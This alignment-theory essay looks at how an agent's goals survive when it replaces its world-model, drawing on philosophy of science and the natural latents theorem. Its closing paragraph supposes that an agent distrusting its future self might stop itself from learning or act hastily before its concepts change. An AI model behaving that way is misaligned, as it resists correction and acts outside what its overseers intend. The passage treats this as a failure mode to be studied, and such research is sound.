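An agent improves its model only if it has a reason to. The tribe that performs a ritual every morning has none, because the sun always rises as predicted. One reader of *Embedded World-Models* thinks every agent has a reason, because its model is smaller than the world and so it will always choose worse actions than it could have. The reader cites a theorem by Conant and Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But a regulator only has to distinguish states that call for different actions. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees has to detect whether the room is too cold, and it would do no better if it also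 tracked the air molecules. An agent with modest goals can therefore stop improving its model early, while one that wants to cure diseases can use a great deal of detail.

The history of science offers evidence of how often improvements replace old concepts. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that were successful in their day but whose central terms, as far as we now know, refer to nothing. They included theories that relied on crystalline spheres to carry the planets, a fluid called caloric to explain heat, and an ether for light to travel through. Many philosophers have used such cases to argue that our own best theories will probably be discarded too, an argument known as the pessimistic induction. Kyle Stanford's 2006 version is closer to our subject. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced theirs, even though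 the evidence they already had supported the later theories about as well.

Ludwig Fahrbach replied in 2011 that such lists give too much weight to the distant past. The amount of scientific work has been growing exponentially. If it doubles every twenty years, the last sixty years account for seven eighths of all the science ever done. He argues that our best theories have mostly been stable over that time, so most of the evidence favours stability.

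Centuries are indeed a poor unit for counting, but growth was exponential earlier too, so a physicist in 1890 could have said the same about classical mechanics. The number of large shifts may have dropped because few large mistakes are left, or because we have corrected only the ones that people are good at finding. In the second case, an agent with different abilities could cause a new series of shifts in fields that have not had one for a long time.

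Accurate predictions don't show that the concepts are nearly right either. In the nineteenth century, Newton's theory predicted the slow turning of Mercury's orbit to within 43 seconds of arc per century, which is just over a hundredth of a degree. General relativity removed the error by replacing gravitational force with curved space and time, so even a small error in the predictions can require a large change in the state space.

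Even if shifts become rarer, they may never stop. Suppose the probability that an agent replaces its state space in year *n* is 1/*n*. A second agent's probability falls faster, as 1/*n*².

| Years | Expected replacements, falling as 1/*n* | Expected replacements, falling as 1/*n*² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1.6 |

Both agents' shifts become rarer, but the first agent's total grows without limit, while the second agent's expected total stays below two however long it runs. After ten years, their records would probably look much alike. A few centuries of science are a similarly short record, so we can't tell from them whether shifts in science will ever end.

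How often the shifts come also depends on how fast the agent learns. If the next large shift requires a tenfold increase in total research, and that total doubles every twenty years, the wait is about 66 years. If the total doubles every year, the wait is a little over three years.

### Which concepts must a better model contain?

Replacing the set of possibilities doesn't always remove the concept that an agent's goal is about. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden (latent) variables. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its hidden variable is fully determined by the second agent's.

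Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 25 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. You pick a coin at random and toss it 200 times. The hidden variable is the kind of coin, and it has two useful properties.

- Mediation: once you know the kind of coin, the first hundred tosses give you no further information about the second hundred.
- Redundancy: you can tell the kind of coin from either hundred tosses alone. If you go by whether more than half are heads, the chance of a mistake is less than one in a million.

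A variable with both properties, mediation and redundancy, is a natural latent. Now suppose another agent has never thought about kinds of coin. Its hidden variable might be which of ten machines made the coin, or the shape of the metal. We know only that this variable also has the mediation property, so the first hundred tosses and the second hundred are independent once you know its value. Suppose for now that the redundancy is perfect, so both hundreds always indicate the same kind of coin. If the other agent's variable left the kind of coin uncertain, say with a probability of one half for each of two kinds, the two independent readings would disagree half the time. They never disagree, so the other agent's variable must determine the kind of coin.

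The result also holds approximately when the two properties do. Wentworth and Lorell show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation. The second agent doesn't need to share any of the first agent's concepts.

The theorem makes de Blanc's example of temperature less alarming. In a room at an even temperature, you can measure the temperature in any corner, and once you know it, studying the air in one corner helps you predict almost nothing more about the air in a distant one. So temperature is roughly a natural latent. If a quantum model makes the same predictions about the air and has hidden variables that account for whatever the corners have in common, those variables should determine the temperature, even if no variable in the model has that name. The agent's goal then still refers to something, although the agent may have to do a lot of work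 to find it.

"Liberal" is a harder case. Suppose you could tell whether Jan is a liberal from her views on taxes alone, or from her views on immigration alone, and the label explained everything the two had in common. Then any good model of her opinions would contain the label in some form. But if many people agree with liberals about taxes and with conservatives about immigration, redundancy fails, because neither view alone reliably identifies a liberal, and a better model may not include the label.

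The theorem's main limitation is that it requires both agents to make the same predictions. An agent usually replaces its model because the new one predicts better, so the guarantee covers only the observations about which the two models agree. In the old corridor, an agent could identify cell 3 by counting its steps from the left end or the steps remaining to the right end. The two methods always agreed, so cell 3 had the redundancy that a natural latent needs. In the five-cell corridor, the two methods identify different cells. The goal became ambiguous because a prediction that had made the concept redundant turned out to be false.

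Simultaneity is similar, but the size of the error is easier to see. A goal that requires two things to happen at the same time still works in practice at the speed of a train, where observers' disagreement about which events are simultaneous is too small to notice, but not at 60 per cent of the speed of light, where the disagreement is much larger.

### Frequent crises and severe ones

How often an agent replaces its state space is a poor guide to how much each replacement damages its goals. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models. People kept wanting their friends to be well when physicists replaced the solid-ball model of the atom with one that has clouds of electrons. In a footnote, Demski and Garrabrant add that they would also like to say what happens to values when the high-level model changes radically. An agent that cares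 about people could adopt a new theory of matter every year without trouble, and then have one severe crisis when it changed its view of what a person is.

A rough measure of a crisis's severity is the share of the agent's choices that its old goal no longer determines. Suppose one agent goes through a hundred crises, each of which leaves a random one in a thousand of its choices undetermined. Its goal then fails to determine about 9.5 per cent of its choices. Another agent has a single crisis that leaves half of its choices undetermined, so it loses much more of its goal than the first.

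Small crises can still add up if each new goal is a translation of the last one. Suppose each replacement leaves two equally good ways to read the goal, as with the two candidates for old cell 3. After ten replacements, there may be 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible readings, and the agent will have picked one with nothing to guide it. It would do better to go back each time to the original goal and the reasons for it. If the programmer had recorded that cell 3 mattered because it was next to an exit at the right end, the goal would be the cell next to that exit, whether the corridor had five cells or fifty.

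A reader of *Embedded World-Models* suggests that an agent could always keep the model in which its values were first defined and add new models alongside it. People already use several models, none more detailed than the others, as when they group the same individuals by family, organisation or ideology. This could work well for the agent that cares about people and keeps revising its physics. But the extra models take up memory, which a small agent has little of, and the agent still has to connect the old model with what it now believes. A robot that kept its four-cell map would know what it wanted, but it would have to decide where cell 3 was before it could go there.

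An agent that expects such changes also has reason to distrust its future self. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent's future self is another part of its environment, and that the agent has to be able to trust it. Building a better successor is much the same problem, because the successor has to respect the goals of something less intelligent that may not even use the right ontology. If an agent expects its later self to interpret its goal in a way it would now reject, it may try to stop itself from learning, or act quickly before its concepts change. It could therefore behave badly before any crisis occurs.
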